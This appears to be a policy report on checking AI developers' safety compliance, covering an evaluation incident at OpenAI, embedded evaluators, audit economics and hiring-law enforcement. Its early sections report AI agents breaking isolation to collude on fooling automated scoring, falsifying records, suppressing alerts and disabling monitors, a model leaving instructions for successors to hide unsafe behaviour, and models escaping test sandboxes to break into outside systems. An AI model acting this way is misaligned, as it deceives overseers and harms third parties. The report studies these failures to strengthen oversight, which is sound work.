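OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of trouble. They covered many of its large training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This estimate may be optimistic, because the company improved its monitoring using what it learned from the investigation. Alerts also help only if staff act on them, and staff let the evaluation continue after the alert on 27 June.

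A reviewer who sampled only training runs might have confirmed that the monitors worked. To find the gap, the reviewer would have had to get a list of every activity in which models used tools and check each one for a monitor. That requires procedural and technical evidence, which a minimalist compliance review would not include.

### What the two investigations established

On 26 August, the day OpenAI published its findings, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Three investigators had spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files. They found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had communicated, and that about 700 of them joined the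 attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scoring worked so that they could fool it, whereas The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes the aim as stealing test solutions.

METR also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the records it evaluated. In October OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). An empty alert log may therefore mean that nothing happened or that the monitor was off. Developers should store logs where models can't change them and compare the logs with separate records, such as network traffic. They should also periodically stage harmless incidents to check that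 the monitor raises an alert.

METR's investigation covered the agents' behaviour and was not a compliance review of OpenAI. OpenAI set the investigation's dates, from 26 June to 13 July, and the terms excluded the company's own investigation and planned remedies. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. The explanation of why OpenAI missed the warnings therefore comes mainly from OpenAI. Its account is fairly credible where it admits failures, such as the missing monitors, but Forlini points out that it omits the exact instructions the researchers gave the agents. Without those instructions, outsiders can't judge how far the researchers contributed to what happened.

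### Why tests of finished models would have missed it

The model mainly responsible for the attack was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so a rule requiring tests before release would not have covered it. Some of the warning signs had appeared during training, and the attack happened during a test. Developers have to control a model before they know what it can do, so reviewers should also check the conditions under which developers train and test models.

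The finished product can also behave differently from the model under test. OpenAI later found that ChatGPT's production software and instructions could make attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times rarer in the same kind of evaluation. If a model attempted such an attack in half of its runs in the research setup but in only 0.5 percent of runs as a finished product, an evaluator who ran the product 100 times would have about a 61 percent chance of seeing no attack.

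Even a perfect test of the finished model would not have revealed that monitors were missing or that staff had dismissed a warning. Outsiders also depend on the company to learn how often such failures happen. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), OpenAI itself told the attorney general's office of more than 80 cases in which it had lost control of agents during testing.

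### Reports from employees

OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble about six weeks before the attack. Employees often learn of a problem before outsiders can, and may tell a reviewer things they haven't told senior management. Homewood and colleagues list reasons they may also keep quiet, including fear of retaliation, doubt that speaking up will change anything, pay that depends on the company's success, and worry about breaking a confidentiality agreement. A whole team may stay silent if everyone profits from a release.

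The chance that someone reports a breach depends on how many people know about it. If 20 employees know and each independently has a 10 percent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 88 percent. With three witnesses, it is 27 percent. If better protection doubled each person's chance of reporting, the figure for three witnesses would rise to 49 percent. These figures are too high if colleagues persuade one another to stay silent.

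Anonymous channels and private interviews help protect staff from retaliation, but an anonymous report exposes its author if only three people could have written it. A reviewer can reduce this risk by interviewing the whole team, so that nobody can tell which interview produced the finding. Staff also need a legal ban on retaliation and a confidentiality agreement that plainly permits reports to reviewers and regulators. These protections have to cover everyone likely to see a breach, including contractors. A designer can't assume that the law already covers them all, since late amendments to California's SB 53 narrowed who qualifies.

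Employees who doubt that a report will achieve anything need evidence that someone will act on it. A company can promise a written answer within ten days and give whoever receives the report the power to pause the work. It can also reward compliance and penalise non-compliance, so that staff don't gain from silence. An employee may misunderstand what is happening or see only part of it, so the recipient should treat a report as a reason to inspect rather than as proof.

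### Agreements between states

A government that wants to evade an agreement may hide its data centres, which a company that invites a reviewer usually won't do. The working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how states could verify rules on AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. Each state would have to confirm that the other's declared work complies with the rules, and that there is no undeclared work in known or hidden facilities. The paper describes six layers of verification.

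| Layer | How it would work | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log traces of their activity for confidential analysis | Some features are common, but technical problems remain and states may have to replace insecure chips |
| Network taps | Devices vetted by both sides compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | Existing chips could use some versions, but the strongest need new hardware |
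| Analog sensors | Sensors measure, for example, power use, and analysts check whether the declared work accounts for it | Existing chips could use them, but states need better methods of analysis and separate trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Ready to set up, with uncertain results |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Simple and with precedents, but staff may lie undetected |
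| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted signals and cyber operations | Already in use, but other countries can't easily verify the findings |

Baker and colleagues think that a full version of any layer could verify compliance by itself, and that several together would make up for one another's weaknesses. But they warn that states could probably get around the chip-based and device-based layers until research makes substantial progress, so for now verification would depend mostly on people. The layers are also not fully independent, since a small and loyal team could defeat both whistleblower programmes and interviews.

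Hidden facilities are probably the hardest to check. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, ask which measures stop working as violations require less computing. They expect that states can keep monitoring known facilities, which they can shut down as a last resort, and tracking new chips, because a few companies dominate production. Finding existing chips in hidden places becomes unmanageable first. Satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones.

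The research organisation Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips, about 78 percent, to the companies that own them. It identified the facilities that house just 15 percent, although it looked only for large facilities. A thorough search by governments would find more, but at least hundreds of thousands of chips have no known owner.

Growth in computing also shortens the time a state has to respond to a violation. In Gan's model of a pause between two countries, this causes cooperation to break down in month 18.9. The lagging country starts six months behind but at first needs 12 months of secret work to catch up, because it initially gets 81 percent of its progress from the leader's ideas and runs out of ideas to copy as the gap closes. Computing capacity doubles every six months, so by month 18.9 the catch-up time has fallen to 6.9 months.

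Suppose inspectors take six months to discover a secret programme. If the programme began at the start of Gan's pause, the other country would have six months left to respond after the discovery. If it began in month 18.9, the other country would have less than one month, and if it began after two years, the violator would catch up before anyone noticed. If the lagging country had as much computing power as the leader, it could catch up within 4.4 months even at the start of the pause, so these inspectors would always be too late.

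In the same example, a verified promise by both countries to do matching safety research extends cooperation to month 25.5. That is still much shorter than the five-year pause that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes for the United States and China. Gan's illustrative model counts only the resources spent on monitoring, so countries may stop cooperating sooner if inspections also reveal military or commercial secrets. Limits on new computing capacity during the pause would delay the end of cooperation.

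### False alarms

Even a fairly accurate check produces many false alarms when breaches are rare. Suppose 5 percent of parties are in breach, and a check catches 90 percent of them but wrongly flags 10 percent of those that comply. Among 1,000 parties, the check would on average flag 45 of the 50 in breach and 95 of the 950 that comply.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In breach | 45 | 5 | 50 |
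| Complying | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 alarms are correct, about one third. If 30 percent of the parties were in breach, 79 percent of the same check's alarms would be correct. An estimate of past compliance therefore helps an inspector judge how likely a new alarm is to be correct, as well as choose where to look.

A second independent check of equal quality would confirm about 41 of the 45 real breaches and about 10 of the 95 false alarms. About 81 percent of the confirmed alarms would be real breaches, but the second check would miss four or five offenders that the first had caught. The improvement is smaller if both checks rely on the same misleading evidence, such as a log that an agent has altered.

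Automatic monitors need far greater accuracy because they check so many harmless runs. If one run in 10,000 involves a breach, a monitor with the same error rates would raise about 1,100 false alarms for every real one. Staff who receive that many false alarms will soon learn to dismiss alerts. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for unresolved alerts protects against this, but the company can sustain the rule only if false alarms are rare.

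Between states, a second check also takes time that the other country needs to respond. If confirmation takes two months, it uses a sixth of the 12 months available at the start of Gan's pause, but more than a third of the 5.7 months available after two years. An agreement can allow for this by letting inspectors enter a suspected site or briefly switch off its chips after the first alarm, and delaying responses that are hard to reverse until the alarm is confirmed.

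## Choosing, paying and protecting evaluators

Every check on a developer depends on whoever carries it out. Evaluators have their own interests and limits, so a designer must also consider how they might fail. Their failures have four main causes, which need different remedies.

| Cause | What goes wrong | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on the client | The evaluator softens a finding to keep a contract, its access or a friendship | Someone other than the developer selects and pays the evaluator |
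| Limited access | The evaluator never sees the records that would reveal a problem | Guaranteed access, and a public list of what the evaluator couldn't see |
| Too little skill or staff | The evaluator has the evidence but misses or misreads it | Larger teams and a second evaluator |
| Unsafe testing | The test harms outsiders or exposes the developer's secrets | Isolated tests, good security and a clear duty of care |

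These remedies can conflict. Deeper access gives an evaluator more to lose if the developer withdraws it, which can make the evaluator more dependent on the developer. Barring everyone with ties to a developer may leave too few people who understand the models.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on dependence comes from environmental audits. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with a high potential for pollution to hire private auditors, who visit three times a year and send their readings to the state regulator. From the start, an audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But the plants chose and paid their auditors. They paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000, so auditors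 were probably skipping some measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe how they worked with the regulator to change these terms for a random half of 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
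- Engineering colleges that did not compete for these audits made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The colleges also visited a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. About 29 percent of the auditors' readings there falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. For fine particles, an air pollutant, the auditors reported 7 percent of readings above the limit, while the colleges found 59 percent. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Under the new system, the share of false readings fell by 23 percentage points,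 or about 80 percent.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. They were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new system, so the improvement can't be due only to better firms joining it.

Plants polluted less in response to the more honest reports. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at those under the old one. Water pollution clearly fell, while the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the limits hardly rose, because the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so an honest report put these plants at the greatest risk. The average effect depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system,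 and capping the highest 1 percent of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution under the new system jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay had an effect of its own, but that comparison was not randomised. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts depend on one another. If plants still choose their auditors, auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with back-checks. A higher fee without back-checks leaves room for bribes, and random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring.

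### What carries over to AI

An AI evaluator that depends on repeat business has the same incentive to report mildly as Gujarat's auditors. Suppose a developer pays $2 million for a review and has a 90 percent chance of rehiring the evaluator after a mild report, but a 40 percent chance after a harsh one. A harsh report then costs the evaluator an average of $1 million in future fees. If an outside body assigns evaluators without regard to their past findings, a harsh report costs the evaluator no future fees. The same reasoning applies to an unpaid evaluator that wants to keep its access.

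A good reputation is not enough protection either, because the same firms in Gujarat reported differently under different terms. But four features of the experiment are hard to reproduce.

Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year and 34 in the second, whereas frontier AI has only a handful of specialist evaluation organisations. One of the best known, METR, has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC (2026). If only three evaluators are qualified, each will probably be assigned to the same developer again soon, even if assignments are random.

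The colleges also used the same equipment and procedures as the auditors, so a large difference was good evidence of a false reading. AI evaluators have no agreed method, so two of them may honestly disagree, and a bonus for matching the second evaluator could reward conformity. Repeating a test is easier for AI in one respect, because a developer can store the exact version of a model, whereas pollution changes from day to day.

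The Gujarat auditors reported more than 13,000 readings, but a review of an AI developer may depend on a few findings. If each finding has a 20 percent chance of being rechecked, there is an 89 percent chance that at least one of ten falsified findings will be rechecked, but an 80 percent chance that a single falsified finding will not be. A designer should therefore have a second evaluator check every finding that could decide whether a model is released, and use random checks for the rest.

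Finally, Gujarat's regulator could act on what it learned. In the year before the experiment, it cut off utilities to about 10 percent of the plants. An honest report on an AI developer will have less effect if the only consequence is bad publicity.

Credit-rating agencies are a contrasting case, because they had skilled staff and their basic conflict of interest survived several reforms: debt issuers generally pay the agencies that rate their debt. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Griffin and Tang of one agency's ratings of CDOs, which are securities backed by bundles of debt. The agency's internal surveillance team judged the CDOs more accurately than its business-oriented ratings team did, and the gap between the two teams' assessments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings of the same companies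 differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

These studies were not experiments, so they are weaker evidence than the results from Gujarat. They still suggest that an AI evaluator with excellent staff can report too favourably. In 2008 New York's attorney general got the agencies to require payment up front. This stops a client from withholding the fee after a bad rating, but the client can still go elsewhere next time.

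### Anthropic's evaluators

Before autumn 2026, outside evaluators mostly tested models shortly before release. OpenAI, for instance, had supported independent tests of early versions since GPT-4. On 12 September, Amodei and Altman promised embedded evaluators, who would work inside the companies with access like an employee's.

Anthropic announced its first full arrangement on 15 October. Six METR employees received office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic fears that architectural details could leak because evaluators may also work for its competitors, but says it will generally try to share those details, after internal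 approval, when the stakes justify it (Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*). Even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work. This protects Anthropic's secrets but leaves fewer colleagues who can check the team's reasoning.

METR has the highest of three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require redactions.

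SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at the lowest level. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic will then consider giving it more access and more freedom to publish. This is a sensible way to build trust, but it gives SecureBio a reason to avoid offending Anthropic. A designer could remove that incentive by stating in advance which security and quality requirements SecureBio has to meet to qualify.

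Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, will evaluate models, attack them to find weaknesses and assess whether they behave as intended. Its partnership is at an early stage and gives it more limited access and publication rights than METR has.

Staff numbers may limit what METR can do. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a frontier developer and would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Anthropic compares its scheme with banks, but banks have larger teams of resident examiners who rotate. Krell sells security services and may favour more auditing, but his point about workload is plausible.

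### OpenAI's agreements

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes most of the terms, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* adds Transluce's task. (Mowshowitz is the blogger thezvi.)

| Assessor | Task | Access and reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Assess whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved staff; two public reports |
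| Goodfire | Analyse models' internal workings during training to find and correct problems | Researchers work inside OpenAI; reports mainly to its staff and publishes some findings |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that existing tests missed | Versions of the model saved during the run, with training, test and monitoring records |
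| Transluce | Look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | Some of OpenAI's internal resources, according to what the work requires |

METR can set its own priorities within the chosen run. It also has a preliminary agreement to assess OpenAI's monitors.

Apollo will test four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that demanding tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI had earlier found GPT-5.6 Sol leaving instructions during training for future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. Apollo's terms are the most detailed of the four sets, so they are the easiest to compare with METR's at Anthropic.

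| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team and duration | Six people, no end date reported | Six people for four months |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | Agreed claims, models and periods |
| Contact with staff | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague, outside the excluded categories | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo can suggest others |
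| What the company can withhold | Customer data, privileged information and model architecture | Information it can't share for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance | Apollo publishes its own conclusions, but OpenAI may redact confidential information, including supporting evidence |
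| Response to redactions | METR can say publicly whether it thinks they were justified | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

OpenAI can't withhold or redact information merely because it is unfavourable. But Apollo may publish what it learns in conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a weekend. If the logs from that weekend are missing, Apollo may need OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and how it limits the conclusions, but not what the engineer said.

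These terms give assessors much less access than an employee has. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read Slack, where staff discuss their work. If an employee who lacks approval approaches Apollo's team, the team must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

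Anthropic came closer to its pledge, at least for METR. Withholding model architecture is still a serious limit, because architecture can affect how easy it is to monitor a model's reasoning. OpenAI said its agreements support its commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but thinks OpenAI may be retreating from Altman's stronger promise, which the company did not mention. If the accord requires only an independent auditor, OpenAI could comply without giving anyone the access an employee has.

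### Money, other business and personal ties

According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic says that evaluators need expertise, financial and operational independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. Faculty doesn't obviously meet the independence condition. Anthropic pays Faculty directly, and Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Each company also expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial business with the laboratories they assess. By that standard, Accenture would probably have to choose between evaluating Anthropic and doing other business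 with it.

Anthropic defends paying Accenture by saying that the work is urgent and that there is no settled system for funding evaluators. It thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. That concession is reasonable, but this temporary arrangement needs an end date, or it could last for years.

METR accepts no funding from AI companies and relies on individual donors, philanthropic organisations and public bodies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. It is less clear who pays for the work of Apollo, Goodfire and Transluce at OpenAI. Goodfire has shown some independence, reportedly turning down an OpenAI takeover worth more than $5 billion, but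 Mowshowitz thinks its assessment looks much like contract work.

An evaluator that refuses fees can still depend on AI companies. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR acknowledged that AI companies had given it computing credits and non-public access. The access can matter more than the credits, because METR can't assess unreleased models without it.

Social ties are harder to measure. METR's team now works in Anthropic's offices alongside the people whose conduct it assesses, and because the field is small, evaluators may have friends, former colleagues or future employers at the laboratories. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Max Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors can't remain impartial once they are deeply involved in their clients' interests. Even an honest evaluator who likes the safety team may accept its explanation too readily. But the same ties can help an evaluator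 learn about problems, so a designer shouldn't exclude everyone who knows someone at a laboratory. Instead, the designer should require evaluators to disclose close relationships and keep those with a direct conflict off the relevant work.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

Evaluators depend on employees willing to talk to them. OpenAI confirmed on 1 October that it had dismissed three people, later identified as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three worked on safety, and two had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

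OpenAI says an investigation found that three employees it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. The work in question involved an outside organisation that evaluates models, according to AFP's *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, the company said it had found a breach of trust beyond what the three described and had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI suspected them of leaking details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher. Security staff examined their personal phones and found that some of the three had set their messages to that researcher to disappear.

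The researchers call the stated reason a pretext. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He also wrote that he had never shared the company's intellectual property (KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026)). The three said they never received a written explanation of which information they had allegedly mishandled. They wrote in their open letter that they had followed the working norms of the time and had discussed their outside contacts with board members and senior executives (Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*).

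The two sides agree that contact with outsiders played a part, but disagree about whether the researchers had permission for it and whether they disclosed anything they shouldn't have. Disappearing messages are consistent with either a leak or ordinary caution about privacy. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most outside commentators believed the researchers, but outsiders had not seen the evidence from OpenAI's investigation.

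The dismissals can discourage other employees even if they were justified. Balesni said that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their phones for messages to outside groups. A designer can reduce this fear by listing in writing what staff may share with each evaluator, appointing someone to answer questions about unclear cases, and keeping a record of the answers. Before a company dismisses someone over contact with an evaluator, an independent reviewer could examine the evidence without publishing trade secrets.

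### Accidents during tests

A test of hacking ability gives a model tools and a target, and sometimes removes its usual safeguards. If the test environment has a fault, the model may attack real systems. Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that Claude models had reached the open internet from cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be sealed off, and had broken into the systems of outside organisations. METR is investigating these incidents. As in the attack on Hugging Face, the victims had not agreed to take part in a test.

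Outside evaluation makes it harder to know who is responsible for isolating the model. If a developer supplies the model and a contractor builds the environment, each may assume that the other has checked the connections and so miss a fault.

The contract should name one person responsible for isolating the model and require a second person to confirm the isolation before testing starts. They can check it by running a harmless program that tries every route to the internet. During the test, someone has to watch the network traffic and have the power to stop the run at once. If the model gets out, the developer and the evaluator should warn anyone it may have reached within a fixed time, such as 24 hours, even if they don't yet know the cause. The developer decided to supply a dangerous model, so it shouldn't be able to transfer all liability to the evaluator.

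Evaluators also have to protect what developers give them. METR disclosed two security incidents in August 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. Attackers could do much more damage with a key to an unreleased model without safeguards, so an evaluator with employee-level access needs security at least as good as the developer's.

### The designer's choices

At present OpenAI and Anthropic select their own evaluators. An independent body could keep a list of qualified evaluators and assign them at random, after excluding those with other business with the developer. The developer could object to an evaluator on security grounds, but the body would decide whether to exclude the evaluator. It would also have to train or certify more evaluators, because random selection from two or three names offers little protection.

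Developers can pay into a common fund, for instance in proportion to what they spend on training models. The fund would pay evaluators a fee set in advance and high enough to cover the work. Payment shouldn't depend on the result, but part of it can depend on accuracy where a second evaluator can repeat the measurement. For judgments with no agreed answer, a flat fee is safer. Developers shouldn't hold a majority on the fund's board, because they could then cut the budget after a critical report.

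Rotation limits personal ties, but new evaluators need time to understand a company. If the two longest-serving members of a six-person team are replaced each year, nobody stays longer than three years and four members always have at least a year's experience. Rotation has to follow a fixed schedule so that a developer can't use it to remove a critic. It shouldn't be the main safeguard, since Gujarat already limited audit firms to three years at a plant when 29 percent of readings were false passes. Banning evaluators from taking a job at the developer for a year after they leave the team would reduce the temptation to please a future employer.

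METR's publication terms at Anthropic are a better starting point than Apollo's at OpenAI, because the categories for redaction are narrow and set in advance. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR also proposed private staff interviews, timely publication and disclosure of limits on access and redactions. A designer can add a deadline, such as 30 days, and an outside arbiter who can read the redacted passages. If a report changes after discussions with the developer, readers should be able to compare the versions. METR (2026) made this possible for its review of a chapter of Anthropic's February risk report by publishing the original and updated versions with an appendix on the differences. By contrast, Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary of its Claude Opus 5.5 evaluation before publication, although METR approved the final text and disclosed the arrangement.

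Double-checking an evaluation requires the developer to store the tested version of the model, the instructions and the results. A second evaluator would repeat every decisive test and a random sample of the others, without knowing what the first one found. The two should have different funders and use different methods where possible, since a shared cause of failure could mislead both. The second evaluator should also interview some staff and look for evidence that the first never requested, because repeating tests can't reveal problems that those tests can't detect.

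## Binding companies that deploy models

Independent evaluators can examine a few developers closely, but thousands of companies may use each developer's models. Many of these deployers are small and have no AI specialists. They know what they use a model for, but not how the developer trained it or what went wrong in testing. They are also hard to observe, because an outsider may not know that they use AI.

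### How a safeguard reaches a deployer

Suppose a developer wants a person to review any decision by its model to reject a job applicant. A software vendor builds a hiring tool on the model, and an employer leases the tool. The safeguard then has to pass through both the vendor and the employer before it affects what a recruiter does.

| Layer | What it adds | How the safeguard can get lost |
|---|---|---|
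| Usage policy | The developer lists forbidden uses, including rejection without review | The vendor accepts the policy but leaves this rule out of its own terms |
| Contract | The employer promises the vendor that a person will review each rejection | Nobody checks |
| Access controls | The developer or vendor limits who can use the tool and for what | An approved user shares an account |
| Law | The employer owes the duty to the state too | The employer decides that the law doesn't cover its tool |
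| Internal procedure | A named recruiter reviews each rejection | The recruiter is too busy and approves everything |

The employer pays the vendor, so the vendor has little reason to ask how many rejections the recruiter actually reviewed. Access controls depend less on goodwill. Software can block a rejection until a second person enters a reason, although it can't detect whether that person considered the case.

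*Navigating AI Compliance* (Tkeshelashvili and Saade, 2024) sorts eleven failures in other industries into institutional, procedural and performance failures. In the hiring example, the failure is institutional if the employer's managers never cared about the reviews. It is procedural if they adopted a policy but gave nobody the training or time to follow it, and a performance failure if a trained recruiter skips the review or the software malfunctions. Disciplining the recruiter would help only with a performance failure.

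### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to have certain automated hiring and promotion tools audited for bias, but it doesn't require them to act on the results, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*. Since July 2023, employers using these tools have had to commission an independent audit every year that compares how the tool treats people of different sexes and races. They must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. Each violation carries a fine of $500 to $1,500 per day.

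*Null Compliance* (2024) examined 391 employers about four months after enforcement began. The researchers trained 155 students to search each employer's website and job listings for up to 30 minutes, as a determined applicant might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in the city, 14 had published an audit and 12 a notice.

More than 5 percent of employers may have complied. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use the same tool while the law covers only one of them, and outsiders can't see how much weight each gives the tool's score. If the students found no audit for an employer, it may use no such tool, may have decided that its tool is exempt, may have published the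 audit where they didn't find it, or may be breaking the law. The study calls this uncertainty "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

The compliance rate depends on how many of the 267 employers had a covered tool, which nobody knows. If only employers with covered tools publish audits, the 14 audits would mean a compliance rate of about 50 percent if 10 percent of the employers had such a tool, but only about 9 percent if 60 percent did.

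The sample was mostly employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent the wider job market, and the search was done early. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found 116 public audits by November 2024. That is many more than the earlier search found, but nobody knows how many there should have been.

The audits that employers publish are probably not typical either. An impact ratio compares a group's selection rate with that of the most favoured group, and a ratio below 0.8 is a conventional warning sign of discrimination in US employment law. Only 9 of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market have ratios below 0.8, and some had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. Those clients may have been acting rationally, because a discrimination case can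 cost far more than the maximum fine, which *Null Compliance* puts at $547,500 a year. In December 2025 New York State also expressly allowed discrimination claims based on a practice's effects, without proof of intent, and a bad audit could help a rejected applicant make such a claim.

### How the city enforced the law

The State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged it ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the responsible city department reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases in the same audits. The staff also made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75 percent of the calls about hiring tools never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY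 State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

The department took its 32 companies from lists of employers that had already published audits, so even a perfect review would have missed every employer that published nothing. An employer could therefore avoid scrutiny by ignoring the law, while one that published an imperfect audit risked a fine.

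The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources forced it to rely on complaints. The first claim is weak because most complaints may never have reached the department. The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to investigate fully the potential violations that the Comptroller had found.

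The city has since become more active. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) reports plans to add 71 positions to the department's staff of 450, and a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists. The new staff will also work on pricing, subscriptions and delivery workers' pay, so it is too early to say how much they will improve oversight of hiring tools.

Even with more staff, the city would struggle to interpret a missing audit. A better law would require every employer above a certain size to declare each year, in a public register, that it uses no automated hiring tool, that it uses a covered one, or that it considers its tool exempt and why. A missing declaration would be a breach, and an inspector could disprove a false one by comparing the register with vendors' customer lists. The city's powers cover employers but not vendors based elsewhere, so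 a state or federal law would probably have to require those lists.

### The European Union's postponed duties

The EU's AI Act also puts duties on deployers, but only for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and have competent people oversee it. They must also report risks and incidents, and deployers that use the system in the workplace must inform workers.

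Inspectors can learn more from logs and incident reports than from a missing audit, but deployers may not have these records ready. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that companies offer an organisation chart as proof of human oversight. Real proof would include a named reviewer, the events that require that person to step in, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally. Most mid-sized companies have a record-keeping policy but often can't prove that it covers the AI system in question.

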